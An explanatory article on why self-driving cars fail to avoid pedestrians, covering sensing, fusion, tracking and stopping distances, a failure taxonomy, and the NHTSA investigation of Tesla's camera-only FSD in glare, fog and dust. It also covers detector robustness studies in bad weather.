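# How self-driving cars fail to avoid pedestrians: poor sensing, conflicting signals, memory errors and malfunction

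## How a self-driving car avoids a pedestrian, and four ways it can fail

A self-driving car has hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, without relying on a human to watch the road. Engineers call this hardware and software an automated driving system, or ADS. The robotaxis of Waymo and Zoox, two American operators, use one. Driver assistance also steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it at all times. Both kinds of system depend on perception, which turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions, speeds and types. Perception now relies heavily on machine learning, in which a neural network learns what a pedestrian looks like from examples instead of a description written in advance.

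An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and other self-driving cars have struck people since, for different technical reasons. Telling those reasons apart requires knowing roughly what should happen between a laser pulse bouncing off a person and the car braking.

### From sensor to brake

Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 25 mph down a city street and a woman steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead. According to Brad Templeton's *How does a robocar see a pedestrian* (2018), the car usually senses her, combines the data from different sensors, classifies her, links her to earlier sightings, predicts her path, plans a response and then brakes. Templeton adds that this order is a simplification, because the steps help one another. For example, the way an object moves helps the car classify it.

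Self-driving cars sense their surroundings mainly with three kinds of sensor. The table is based on *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of how outward-facing sensors go wrong. The note on radar's resolution comes from *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of ways to combine sensors.

| Sensor | What it measures | Where it is weak |
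|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light, as a detailed colour image | Glare, darkness and bad weather; distance only by geometric estimate |
| Lidar | Distance, from the travel time or frequency shift of laser light; the result is a cloud of 3D points | Fog and rain, which scatter the light; surfaces that absorb it |
| Radar | Distance, speed and angle, from millimetre-length radio waves | Low resolution; echoes off several surfaces, which create ghost objects |

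The usual reason for carrying cameras, lidar and radar together is that their weaknesses differ, but cameras and lidar both perform poorly in fog. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of sensors and detectors, rates lidar "very good" and cameras poor in darkness, but rates both poor in heavy rain, fog, snow or dust. Radar still works in those conditions but has trouble distinguishing shapes. A car in thick fog may therefore have good evidence that something is ahead but very little evidence that it is a person.

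A detector searches each image or point cloud for objects and gives each detection a confidence score, often between 0 and 1. The score may not match how often the detector is right. A detector that outputs 0.9 but is right six times in ten is overconfident. Designers commonly choose a threshold below which the software ignores a detection. A high threshold produces misses, while a low one produces false alarms, detections of hazards that do not exist, which can cause needless braking. Misses are usually more dangerous. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, a study of how perception errors lead to collisions, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) calculated that at 130 km/h on a motorway, a one-second false alarm can cause a severe rear-end crash only if the vehicle behind follows within 20 metres. Designers still cannot set the threshold near zero, because a robotaxi that brakes for every shadow is unusable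 in a city.

Sensor fusion combines the data from cameras, radar and lidar into one estimate of what is around the car. The software has to work out that a cluster of lidar points, a radar echo and a patch of pixels all belong to the same pedestrian. Templeton admits that this matching often fails, but he thinks it does little harm as long as one sensor clearly detects an obstacle, because the obstacle stays on the software's list, perhaps twice, with less detail. Whether it stays there depends on the rule the designers chose. Software that brakes only when two sensors detect the same obstacle would leave the unmatched pedestrian off the list.

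Classification gives the object a type. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) distinguishes a misdetection, where the detector reports nothing, from a misclassification, where it reports an object under the wrong label. A wrong label can cause harm even though the car should also avoid cyclists and shopping trolleys, because the label determines which movements the software allows for when it predicts where the object will go. A pedestrian, unlike a car, can suddenly move sideways.

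To predict anything, the system needs a track, a running record of one object that it builds by linking detections over time. A single lidar scan gives an object's position but not its direction of travel. Templeton puts the rate at ten scans a second, so at 25 mph the car travels another 1.1 metres for each extra scan the software waits for. Designers also have to choose how long the system keeps a track after the detections stop.

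The software uses the track and the label to project a cone of paths the woman might take. If the cone crosses the car's planned path, the planner produces a new path. It normally brakes first and steers around her only if braking is not enough. A separate computer passes the command to the brakes.

### How much time the car has

The distance a car needs to stop is the distance it covers while reacting plus the distance it covers while braking:

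d = v·t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. Oboril and colleagues use t = 0.5 seconds and a = 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. At 25 mph, or 11.2 m/s, the car covers 5.6 metres while it reacts and 7.8 metres while it brakes, for a total of 13.4 metres. The woman is 30 metres away, so the car has 16.6 metres to spare, which it covers in about 1.5 seconds at 25 mph.

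So the system can lose up to a second and a half to a bad image, a wrong label or a dropped track, and a bystander would notice only a late, hard stop. If it loses two seconds, it hits the pedestrian at about 21 mph. The extra half second turns a complete stop into an impact at nearly full speed because a car under steady braking loses most of its speed in the last few metres. The margin also shrinks quickly at higher speeds because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 40 mph the same car needs 28.9 metres to stop, leaving almost no margin.

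Most perception errors never hurt anyone. Oboril and colleagues call an error safety-relevant only if it changes what the planner does. When one car follows another, they count a miss as dangerous if the real distance is less than the safe distance but the car perceives it as more. An undetected object counts as infinitely far away. They then multiply the rate of such errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where one would cause a collision. This treats the two as independent, which is doubtful for pedestrians because rain both hides people and lengthens the distance a car needs to stop. They recommend separate calculations for different speeds and driving conditions, which removes part of the problem.

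### Four classes of failure

The four types of failure below are grouped by what happened to the car's information about the pedestrian. This is a working classification, not based on any known standard, and is meant to help crash investigators decide what evidence to look for. The example of the woman at the kerb can illustrate all four types.

*Low-confidence sensing* happens when glare, darkness, fog, dirt or a partly blocked view leaves too little evidence of the person for the system to act. For example, if the sun is low behind the woman and the camera lens is dirty, the detector might score her at 0.3, below the threshold of 0.5. If the score doesn't pass the threshold until the car is 10 metres away, the car has less than the 13.4 metres it needs.

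In a case of *mixed signals*, sensors, classifications or human inputs disagree, and the system resolves the disagreement wrongly or too late. For example, the woman might be standing in front of a parked bus with a life-size advertisement showing people. The lidar detects a solid object two metres in front of the bus, but the camera's classifier labels her as part of the picture. The fusion software gives the camera more weight for two seconds, even though the lidar detects her the whole time.

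A *memory conflict* arises when what the system recorded earlier is lost, discarded or inconsistent with what it senses now. Here the woman walks behind a parked van before she steps out. The car had been tracking her speed and direction well, but after a second without detections the software deletes the track. When she reappears, the software treats her as a new object with no history and needs several scans to detect that she is moving. The stored record can also be a map. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's detailed maps as another input alongside the sensors, acting as "a mental memory". A map can conflict with what the sensors detect if the street has changed since it was mapped.

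*Residual malfunction* is a hardware or software fault, often of unknown cause, that investigators are left with after ruling out the other classes. Suppose the detector scores the woman at 0.95, the sensors agree, the track is unbroken and the planner commands braking on time, but the brakes respond two seconds late. The engineers find a gap in the log and cannot reproduce it.

To a bystander, all four failures look the same because the car does not slow down. Investigators can tell them apart using the car's timestamped records of raw images, point clouds, scores, tracks and commands. Some crashes will still belong to two classes. If glare blinds the camera while the lidar keeps working, for example, the camera's sensing is low-confidence and the two sensors also disagree.

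### Malfunction and functional insufficiency

Safety engineers in the car industry use an older and simpler division, reflected in two international standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunction, meaning hazards that arise because an electrical or electronic system departs from its intended behaviour. Possenti and colleagues describe the standard's chain of events, in which a fault (an abnormal condition, such as a failing laser diode) may produce an error (a wrong value), which may lead to a failure (the system stops doing what it should). ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiency, meaning hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. In that standard, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) adds the idea of a triggering condition, a feature of a scene, such as the low sun behind the woman, that activates a weakness already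 present.

The first two classes fall under ISO 21448. Among its examples of hazardous behaviour without any fault, ISO lists the inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness in the "heuristics used for fusion". A memory conflict can be either a design insufficiency or a malfunction. If the designers specified that a track should lapse after one second and it did, the design was insufficient; if they specified five seconds and a bug erased the track after one, the software malfunctioned. Residual malfunction seems to fall under ISO 26262, though nobody can reliably classify a failure they can't explain, and some failures in that class may be insufficiencies whose triggering condition the investigators missed.

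ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered a kind of systematic fault, but it treats them separately because they need different remedies. ISO 26262 covers departures from intended behaviour that is assumed to be safe, so it doesn't help when the intended behaviour is itself unsafe. The distinction may change, because ISO marked the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025.

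The distinction matters in practice because malfunctions tend to set off alarms. If a lidar stops sending points or a camera image goes black, the car's diagnostic software should notice at once, and Templeton considers nearly all sensor failures this obvious. An insufficiency sets off no alarm. Antonante and colleagues point out that a neural network can give a wrong answer for an input unlike those it learned from, even when its code and hardware have no errors. For example, in a July 2026 recall report published by the American road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), Zoox said that the software on its 105 robotaxis might not detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations, particularly at active emergency scenes. Zoox mentioned no broken part but still reported the problem as a safety defect, so the engineers' distinction made no difference to the recall.

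Other published taxonomies divide failures differently. In the closest one, Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and synergistic faults, the last being combinations. They assign hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262 and environmental faults to ISO 21448. Their environmental class covers most of low-confidence sensing, and their hardware and software classes cover part of residual malfunction. A calibration fault could well appear as mixed signals, because a misaligned camera and the lidar would place the woman in different positions. Their scheme has no equivalent of memory conflict because it stops at the sensor's output, before tracking begins.

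*Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles* (Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel, 2024) instead uses crash reports, initially 588 of them, to derive 15 classes of things that can contribute to a crash, from vehicle mechanics and software threats to weather, lighting and road surface. Pedestrians are part of one class. The scheme describes the scene well but covers very little of what happens inside the car's computer. A car's failure to perceive a woman at dusk would be classed under lighting and vulnerable road users, whether the detector never found her or the tracker lost her. The four-way split has the opposite weakness, since it has no category for a car that perceives a person correctly and then drives badly.

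### How current robotaxis are built, and what one large network changes

The sequence from sensing to braking describes a modular design, in which separate pieces of software pass results to one another. Zoox's account of its own safety methods (2026) still lists localization (finding the car's own position), perception, prediction, planning and control as such pieces. An extra collision checker runs alongside them, with its own perception and algorithms. The Next Web (2026) described this checker as unusual because it can reject a path that the main system has planned.

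Waymo has moved further from the modular pattern. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time for fast reactions. A second, developed from Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes from camera images, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Waymo trains the whole system end to end, so an error in the final driving output leads to corrections through every component, back to the sensor inputs. The model still produces explicit objects along the way, so that engineers and onboard software can check them, and a separate validation layer tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it.

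Tesla presents its design as a single network. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports a post by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, who contrasts this design with those of rivals that separate perception, planning and control. The network takes in camera images, navigation maps and data on the car's own motion.

These accounts all come from companies describing products they want to sell. Waymo says it tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the standards Waymo recommends for everyone also favour its own head start, and that its experience does not settle the debate. The companies' systems may also differ less than their marketing suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems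 are more similar than people think* cites Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who uses "end-to-end" to mean a way of training a network, however many parts it has. The article also notes that Wayve, a British developer that promotes a single network, shows a "safety expert sub-system" in its own diagram. For a crash investigator, the training method matters less than whether the car produces and stores a list of objects that someone can read afterwards.

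Where no such list exists, the four classes of failure can still occur, but they are harder to tell apart. Glare still removes evidence, but there is no score of 0.3 to reveal it. Cameras with overlapping views can still conflict with one another or with the map, but the conflict occurs within the network's calculations, and no log records the two reports and the rule that chose between them. A network that takes in the last few seconds of video has a kind of memory, but it keeps no track whose deletion an engineer could find. Antonante and colleagues observe that engineers can rarely measure directly whether a module is failing, though they can test whether its outputs are plausible and consistent with other outputs. A network that produces only steering and braking commands gives them very few outputs to compare.

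Engineers can still feed the recorded data back into the network with the glare or the parked van removed and see whether it now brakes. This shows which features of the input made a difference, but it is weaker evidence than a log because it does not show what the network had extracted about the woman at the time. Teslarati also reports that Tesla has built tools to make its network interpretable, including one that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions. Uncertainty about what the network extracted most affects the diagnosis of residual malfunction, which investigators reach by elimination. If they can neither confirm nor exclude the other three kinds of failure, they will class unexplained crashes as malfunctions and may mistake a gap in training for a glitch in a chip.

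An object list only partly removes the difficulty. In Waymo's published design, the decoder receives both the listed objects and embeddings, which are long strings of numbers whose meaning the network learned in training. A log could therefore show the woman correctly located and labeled even though the decoder based its path on something else. The separate checks are meant to catch such a path, but how much they catch depends on where they get their information. Zoox says that its checker has its own perception. Waymo calls its validation layer separate but does not say whether it detects objects independently. A checker that relied on the main system's list would approve a path through a person missing from that list.

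## Tesla's camera-only system in glare, fog and dust

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating low-confidence sensing in about 3.2 million Teslas that can run Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is driver assistance that requires supervision. It uses only cameras to perceive the road ahead. NHTSA has counted nine crashes of Teslas using FSD in sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. Only one is known to have involved a pedestrian, who died. Where NHTSA describes what FSD missed in other crashes, it mentions vehicles ahead. Those crashes are still relevant to pedestrians, because a person is smaller than a car and so harder to find in a washed-out image.

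### The crash on Interstate 17

On 27 November 2023, a collision between two vehicles blocked one lane of Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona. According to a police statement in an Associated Press report carried by KQED, two people then pulled up in a Toyota 4Runner and stepped out to help direct traffic. Just after 5 p.m., a 2021 Tesla Model Y hit the 4Runner and one of the two people, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* identifies her as Johna Story and calls hers the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation.

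The sun was on the horizon. Bloomberg obtained video from the Tesla, and the car news site Carscoops describes it. Direct sunlight hides the road ahead, but the rest of the image contains some warning of trouble: a car in the right lane slows down, vehicles are stopped on the right shoulder, and a bystander waves at traffic to slow down. The Tesla veers left, then back toward the road, and hits the 4Runner and Story. The driver told police that cars had stopped in front of him and that by the time he saw them he had nowhere to go.

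The evidence that FSD was on comes from Tesla, which has to report such crashes to NHTSA under a federal rule called the Standing General Order. The police record does not show it, and Carscoops points out that neither the officers nor the driver mentioned FSD. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the document that opened the investigation, includes the death among four crashes that happened after a Tesla entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged.

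The last few seconds are still unclear. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, counts any crash in which FSD was on at some point from 15 seconds before the crash began. Under that definition, either the driver or the software could have made the swerve. NHTSA's published summaries do not include the car's speed in this crash or whether an alert appeared, and Tesla redacts the narratives in its crash reports.

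A police spokesman said the collision happened because the sun was in the driver's eyes, which was why police did not charge the driver. The spokesman said glare had also contributed to the first collision. *NHTSA's investigation into Tesla "full self-driving" has link to Arizona*, a post on an Arizona cycling-law blog, quotes him but argues that a driver, human or automated, who cannot see must slow down. It reports that the Tesla driver was faulted in the crash record for "speed too fast for conditions". Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the parties settled on undisclosed terms, so no trial established what FSD had detected.

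The spokesman's explanation also shows a weakness in supervised driving. Tesla relies on the human driver to catch what FSD misses, but the driver and the cameras faced the same sun. In glare, fog or dust, the driver is likely to miss a hazard at the same time as the system does.

### Failing to detect a person and failing to detect the glare

Suppose a Tesla is driving into a low sun and a woman is standing in its lane 100 metres ahead. Her outline disappears in the bright part of the image, and the detector registers nothing, just as it would if the road were empty.

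Missing a pedestrian in glare may be unavoidable with cameras alone, because software cannot recover an outline that the camera never recorded. Treating the empty result as evidence of an empty road is a separate, more avoidable failure. A degradation detector can recognise a washed-out image from measurable features, such as saturated pixels and low contrast, even when whatever the glare is hiding cannot be identified. The rest of the system can then use the detector's output to determine how far to trust a result that shows an empty road.

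Mud on a lens is easy to recognise because it leaves the same dark patch in frame after frame while the scene moves behind it. Thin fog is harder to recognise because contrast falls gradually and a pale image might just show a pale road. NHTSA's inquiry covers only conditions the car cannot clear itself. It notes that wipers can deal with ordinary rain, headlights can deal with darkness, and a change of exposure can help with light shining into the camera.

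The software then has to estimate how much the poor image matters. Glare across the top of the picture may hide only sky, while a smaller patch over the lane can hide a person. It would be useful to compare the greatest distance at which the system could still detect a pedestrian with the car's stopping distance. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the maximum distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

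Last, the car has to warn the driver or slow down while there is still time. At 75 mph, or 33.5 m/s, a driver who takes an assumed 1.5 seconds to react covers 50 metres before braking, and braking at 8 m/s² takes another 70 metres. An alert has to come at least 120 metres, or 3.6 seconds, before the obstacle. If it comes two seconds before, the car is still doing about 65 mph when it hits. These figures assume that the driver finds the obstacle immediately, which is optimistic when the sun is in their eyes.

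Slowing down early helps more than a warning does. At 40 mph the same driver needs only 47 metres to stop, so the cameras do not have to see as far. NHTSA's description of the alleged defect concentrates on detecting the problem and warning the driver, but the agency also asks Tesla whether the car brakes, slows or steers before handing over. It asks how long FSD takes to recognise that something is obscuring the view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay on, when it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it switches itself off.

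Tesla cannot just make the detector very sensitive, because drivers would soon ignore an alert that came on whenever the sun was low. NHTSA asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made FSD miss more real hazards. The confidence thresholds Tesla chose may therefore matter as much as what its cameras recorded.

### From four crashes to nine

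NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024. It closed that evaluation in March 2026 and the same day opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, which is a more advanced stage of investigation. The table uses NHTSA's opening documents for both.

| | PE24031 | EA26002 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 17 October 2024 | 18 March 2026 |
| Estimated vehicles | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Model years | 2016 to 2024 | 2016 to 2026 |
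| Crashes counted | 4 | 9 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |
| People otherwise injured | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged problem | FSD does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | FSD does not detect that its cameras are degraded and warn the driver appropriately |

There are more vehicles because two more model years are now on the road, which doesn't mean the fault spread. The last row shows a more informative change. NHTSA first asked whether FSD responds properly to poor visibility, which could include failing to see a person. It now alleges specifically that FSD fails to detect when its own vision is poor and to tell the driver.

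Even the first question was a change of approach for the agency. An earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance, led to a recall meant to keep drivers attentive. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the Associated Press that the earlier inquiry had placed the responsibility on drivers and never examined why the cars failed to detect emergency vehicles and stop for them.

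NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the agency's investigation, says that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD either did not detect that its visibility was degraded or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these crashes, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

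Those last two possibilities call for different repairs. If FSD never detected the vehicle, the failure was probably a plain case of low-confidence sensing. If FSD detected the vehicle and then lost it when the image turned white, the failure also involved a memory conflict. In that case, the designers could have made the software keep the track for longer, or slow down when it suddenly lost a nearby car. NHTSA's summary does not give the number of crashes of each kind.

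Tesla began working on an updated degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Arizona death to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. (NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November, a day later than the police do, possibly because it used universal time, which is seven hours ahead of Arizona.) The timing suggests that the death prompted the work, but NHTSA does not say so. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

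Tesla estimated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time. This is a weak claim, because an earlier alert would count as an effect even if the car still crashed. Tesla had an interest in showing that its update worked, yet it apparently could not claim any effect in the other six. In the document opening the engineering analysis, NHTSA's concern covers the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated".

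Nine is also probably too low a count. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The agency plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related. The count also doesn't give a crash rate. Human drivers crash in glare too, as two apparently did on Interstate 17 a few minutes before Story died, and nobody outside Tesla can say whether FSD does so more or less often per mile. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage under FSD, its other assistance modes and manual driving, but a fair comparison would have to be limited to miles driven in poor visibility.

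The problem looks like a functional insufficiency, with the low sun or the dust as the triggering condition, because none of this evidence suggests a broken camera.

### Why Tesla gave up radar

Tesla used to combine its cameras with a forward-facing radar, but in mid-2021 it began moving to a camera-only design called Tesla Vision. According to NHTSA, the company developed its degradation detector during that change and sent it to existing and new cars as a software update. The detector only partly makes up for the lost radar. It can show that the cameras no longer provide useful data about the lane ahead, but it can't measure the distance to an object there, as a radar might have.

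Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended relying on cameras alone by arguing that people drive using only their eyes. He has called lidar a "fool's errand" and argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to choose which data to use when radar and cameras conflict. Conflicting signals are a real danger, but the analogy with human eyesight is weaker in glare, fog and dust. Human vision was also inadequate on Interstate 17, and drivers who cannot see the road are supposed to slow down.

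Critics reply that a camera-only system lacks the sensors needed for full self-driving, and that nearly all other companies developing autonomous vehicles add radar and lidar. The Chinese technology site 快科技, relaying a report by the electric-car site Electrek, says in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) that Tesla engineers reportedly warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. It also says that Musk later conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available. If the message is accurate, he objected at least partly to the radars of the time. 快科技 argues that this reason no longer holds because high-resolution imaging radar has become common. The article is a second-hand account of older reporting, so it is weaker evidence than Tesla's own documents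 would be.

The old radar might not have saved Story. The 4Runner was parked, and car makers have often programmed radar to discount echoes from stationary objects because signs, bridges and metal in the road produce so many. The Associated Press reports that NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation in 2021 after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles. Tesla started removing radar only that year, so many of those cars presumably had it. Radar is more likely to help in fog or dust when the car ahead is moving. A modern radar with higher resolution might do better with a parked car and a person beside it. A second sensor reduces the chance of a miss less if it tends to fail when the first one does, and experiments on checking sensors against one another can measure how often that happens.

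Tesla has instead tried to improve what its cameras record. On an earnings call in April 2025, it announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates degradation from glare. The name suggests that the network works from the camera chip's light measurements before they are processed into an ordinary picture. That could preserve faint detail near the sun that processing would discard. It should help much less in thick fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens.

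NHTSA has asked for a technical description of the feature, test results, and a list of the hardware and software versions that can use it. The list matters because Tesla executives said in April 2026 that the company had changed cameras on older vehicles to address the visibility problems, according to Transport Topics. If photon-counting had solved the problem for every car a year earlier, those vehicles probably would not have needed new cameras.

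### The July 2026 request and the state of the case

According to NHTSA's information request of 2 July 2026, Tesla had already given the agency an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA writes that the document appears "particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The agency asks for all related emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments, and for an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes.

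The document is not public. 快科技 reports it as a possible sign that Tesla knew removing radar carried risks. The Romanian site Playtech is more careful, warning in *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* that the document's title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical scenario. Playtech's caution is right for now, because NHTSA's letter shows only that the agency considers the document relevant.

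Tesla's internal documents often measure performance in "regressions", and NHTSA's letter asks the company to define the term. The agency also requests any validation work on poor visibility from before and after the move to cameras alone, with comparisons across versions. If Tesla ran the same fog and glare tests on both designs, the results would be much better evidence of radar's value than any document's title. A fair comparison would still have to separate the effect of losing radar from the effects of other software changes Tesla made in the same period.

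NHTSA asks about two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", which seem to be the older and newer degradation detectors. For each, it asks how many training examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust, where Tesla set the cut-off, and how often the software was right and wrong. It also asks whether photon-counting led Tesla to adjust those cut-offs. A detector trained on one kind of image may misclassify another, so improving the cameras could make the detector warn too rarely or too often until Tesla retunes it.

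A correct alert helps only if the driver notices it. NHTSA writes that a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asks Tesla for the reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. Removing the chime makes sense if most alerts are false or minor, since drivers tune out a sound they hear often, but it also makes a serious alert easier to miss. NHTSA has not said whether any of the nine cars had the silent yellow alert, so it is not yet known whether the change contributed to any of the crashes.

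Drivers' beliefs about the system affect how closely they watch. NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest drivers may not have known that FSD had met conditions it could not handle, or that they were responsible for intervening. In its request, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate or implies more automation than FSD has. They include a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions", written in reply to someone who said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla also says, in smaller print on its website, that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. The request does not establish that any of the nine drivers had read or believed these posts.

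Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer, or to hand over what it had and ask for more time. Failing to respond can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. It is unclear whether Tesla met the deadline.

NHTSA can close an engineering analysis without a recall, although news reports generally treat it as the last stage before a possible one. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* therefore goes further than the evidence allows. The agency asks Tesla whether it intends to file a safety recall for each change it has made to address the problem and, if not, to give its technical or legal reasons. A recall doesn't always require a visit to a garage. Tesla has twice recalled FSD over other behaviour, including slow rolling through stop signs, and planned to fix both problems with online software updates.

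The investigation still appeared to be open in mid-October 2026, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described it in the present tense. Digital Trends published the article after a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, on 13 October and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that visibility played any part, so the crash does not yet belong with the nine.

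## Tests of how detectors behave when they are unsure

Tesla does not publish FSD's internal confidence scores, so outsiders have to infer from crashes how it behaves in poor visibility. With publicly available detectors, researchers can record the scores directly as a car approaches an object. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) did this at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, but with a stop sign instead of a person.

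### Five detectors and a stop sign

The team ran five detectors on the same camera images. Two, YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, find and label objects in a single pass. The other three, DETR50, DETR101 and RT-DETR, use transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. All five were trained on COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. For each image, the team recorded the score each detector gave the stop sign, set scores below 0.20 to zero, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five scores. A large standard deviation means that the detectors disagree.

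Vassilev and colleagues counted an approach as safe only if the five detectors' mean reached 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and then stayed at or above that level. They put the stopping distance at 25.55 metres for a car doing 30 mph on a dry road. If one detector misses the sign completely, the other four must average 0.94 for the mean to reach 0.75. If two miss it, the mean cannot reach 0.75. The team chose a high threshold to keep false alarms rare, and warns that it is not a universal safety benchmark.

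Most of the tests took place in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The first set of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. A second set of 1,056 added harsher weather, more obstructions and altered signs. The detectors did well in many of these scenarios. Of the weather settings, fog and a low sun worsened their performance the most.

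Obstruction could cause a failure even in clear weather. With a parked ambulance covering part of the sign, the mean was almost zero at 25.55 metres and did not pass the 0.75 threshold until 13.55 metres. With the same ambulance on a rainy night, the mean rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, then fell to 0.55 over the next three metres before rising past the threshold. A dip like that might cause software that had started braking to stop braking.

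### When every detector misses

The team also drove a real car toward a stop sign while a person stood in front of the sign, partly blocking the camera's view of it. A human controlled the car throughout. In the 10 mph run, the mean passed 0.75 about 28 metres from the sign and stayed high until about 12 metres. Near 10 metres it suddenly fell from 0.85 to 0.15, and the standard deviation jumped. The mean recovered at about 7 metres, just before the 6-metre stopping distance.

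In the 25 mph run, the mean and standard deviation both stayed near zero from 39 metres until the car reached 19 metres, its stopping distance with roughly one second allowed for reaction. The mean did not pass 0.75 until about 13 metres. An emergency stop takes 13.4 metres at that speed, so even that would have been marginal at best.

The slow run produced a warning that software could use. If three detectors score an object at 0.9 and two score it at zero, the mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.44, which is large enough for a monitoring program to detect and slow the car down. The faster run produced no such warning, because five scores of zero have a standard deviation of zero, just as five scores of one do. An empty road would also produce five zeros. Vassilev and colleagues call a low mean with a low spread a systemic failure, but they could recognise it only because they knew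 the sign was there.

These detectors receive the same image and were trained on the same photographs, so they probably fail in some of the same situations. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the road is clear. Catching these shared failures requires another source of information, such as a different kind of sensor or a separate check on image quality like Tesla's degradation detector.

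Both patterns should also apply to pedestrians, because neither depends on the object being a sign. The distances don't transfer, because a stop sign is a rigid red octagon in a fixed place that can be mapped in advance, while people move and vary in posture and clothing. People can also be easier to detect than a partly covered sign. In the published image from the slow run, taken 9 metres from the sign, the software had detected the person standing in front of the sign.

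The real-car evidence is also limited. The paper presents only one run at each speed, so the person may have covered more of the sign in the faster run. Motion blur could also explain the difference between the runs, since it affects real cameras at speed but is mostly absent from the CARLA simulator. A commercial system would also have tracking, its own training data and often other sensors.

### People in rain, fog and darkness

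Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime images and then tested them on real photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The table gives the pedestrian results for YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five at detecting people in clear weather. Precision is the share of reported people who are real, and recall is the share of real people that the detector finds.

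| Condition | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 75% | 55% |
| Fog | 72% | 45% |
| Rain | 72% | 42% |
| Snow | 81% | 47% |
| Night | 74% | 36% |

Precision hardly falls in any of these conditions, but recall drops by about a third at night. When this detector detects a person in the dark, it is about as likely to be right as in daylight, but it detects far fewer of the people who are there. An engineer who examined only its detections would therefore find almost no sign of the problem.

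The other detectors had similar trouble. Average precision for people, a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds, fell by 9 to 13% in fog, 21 to 27% in rain and 35 to 49% at night. Different roads and cameras may explain some of that drop, because the clear images came from a different dataset. The detectors were also deliberately handicapped by training only on clear days, which a robotaxi company would avoid. The 55% recall in clear weather is less alarming than it sounds, because the test counts every labelled person in a single image, while a car gets many images of the same person.

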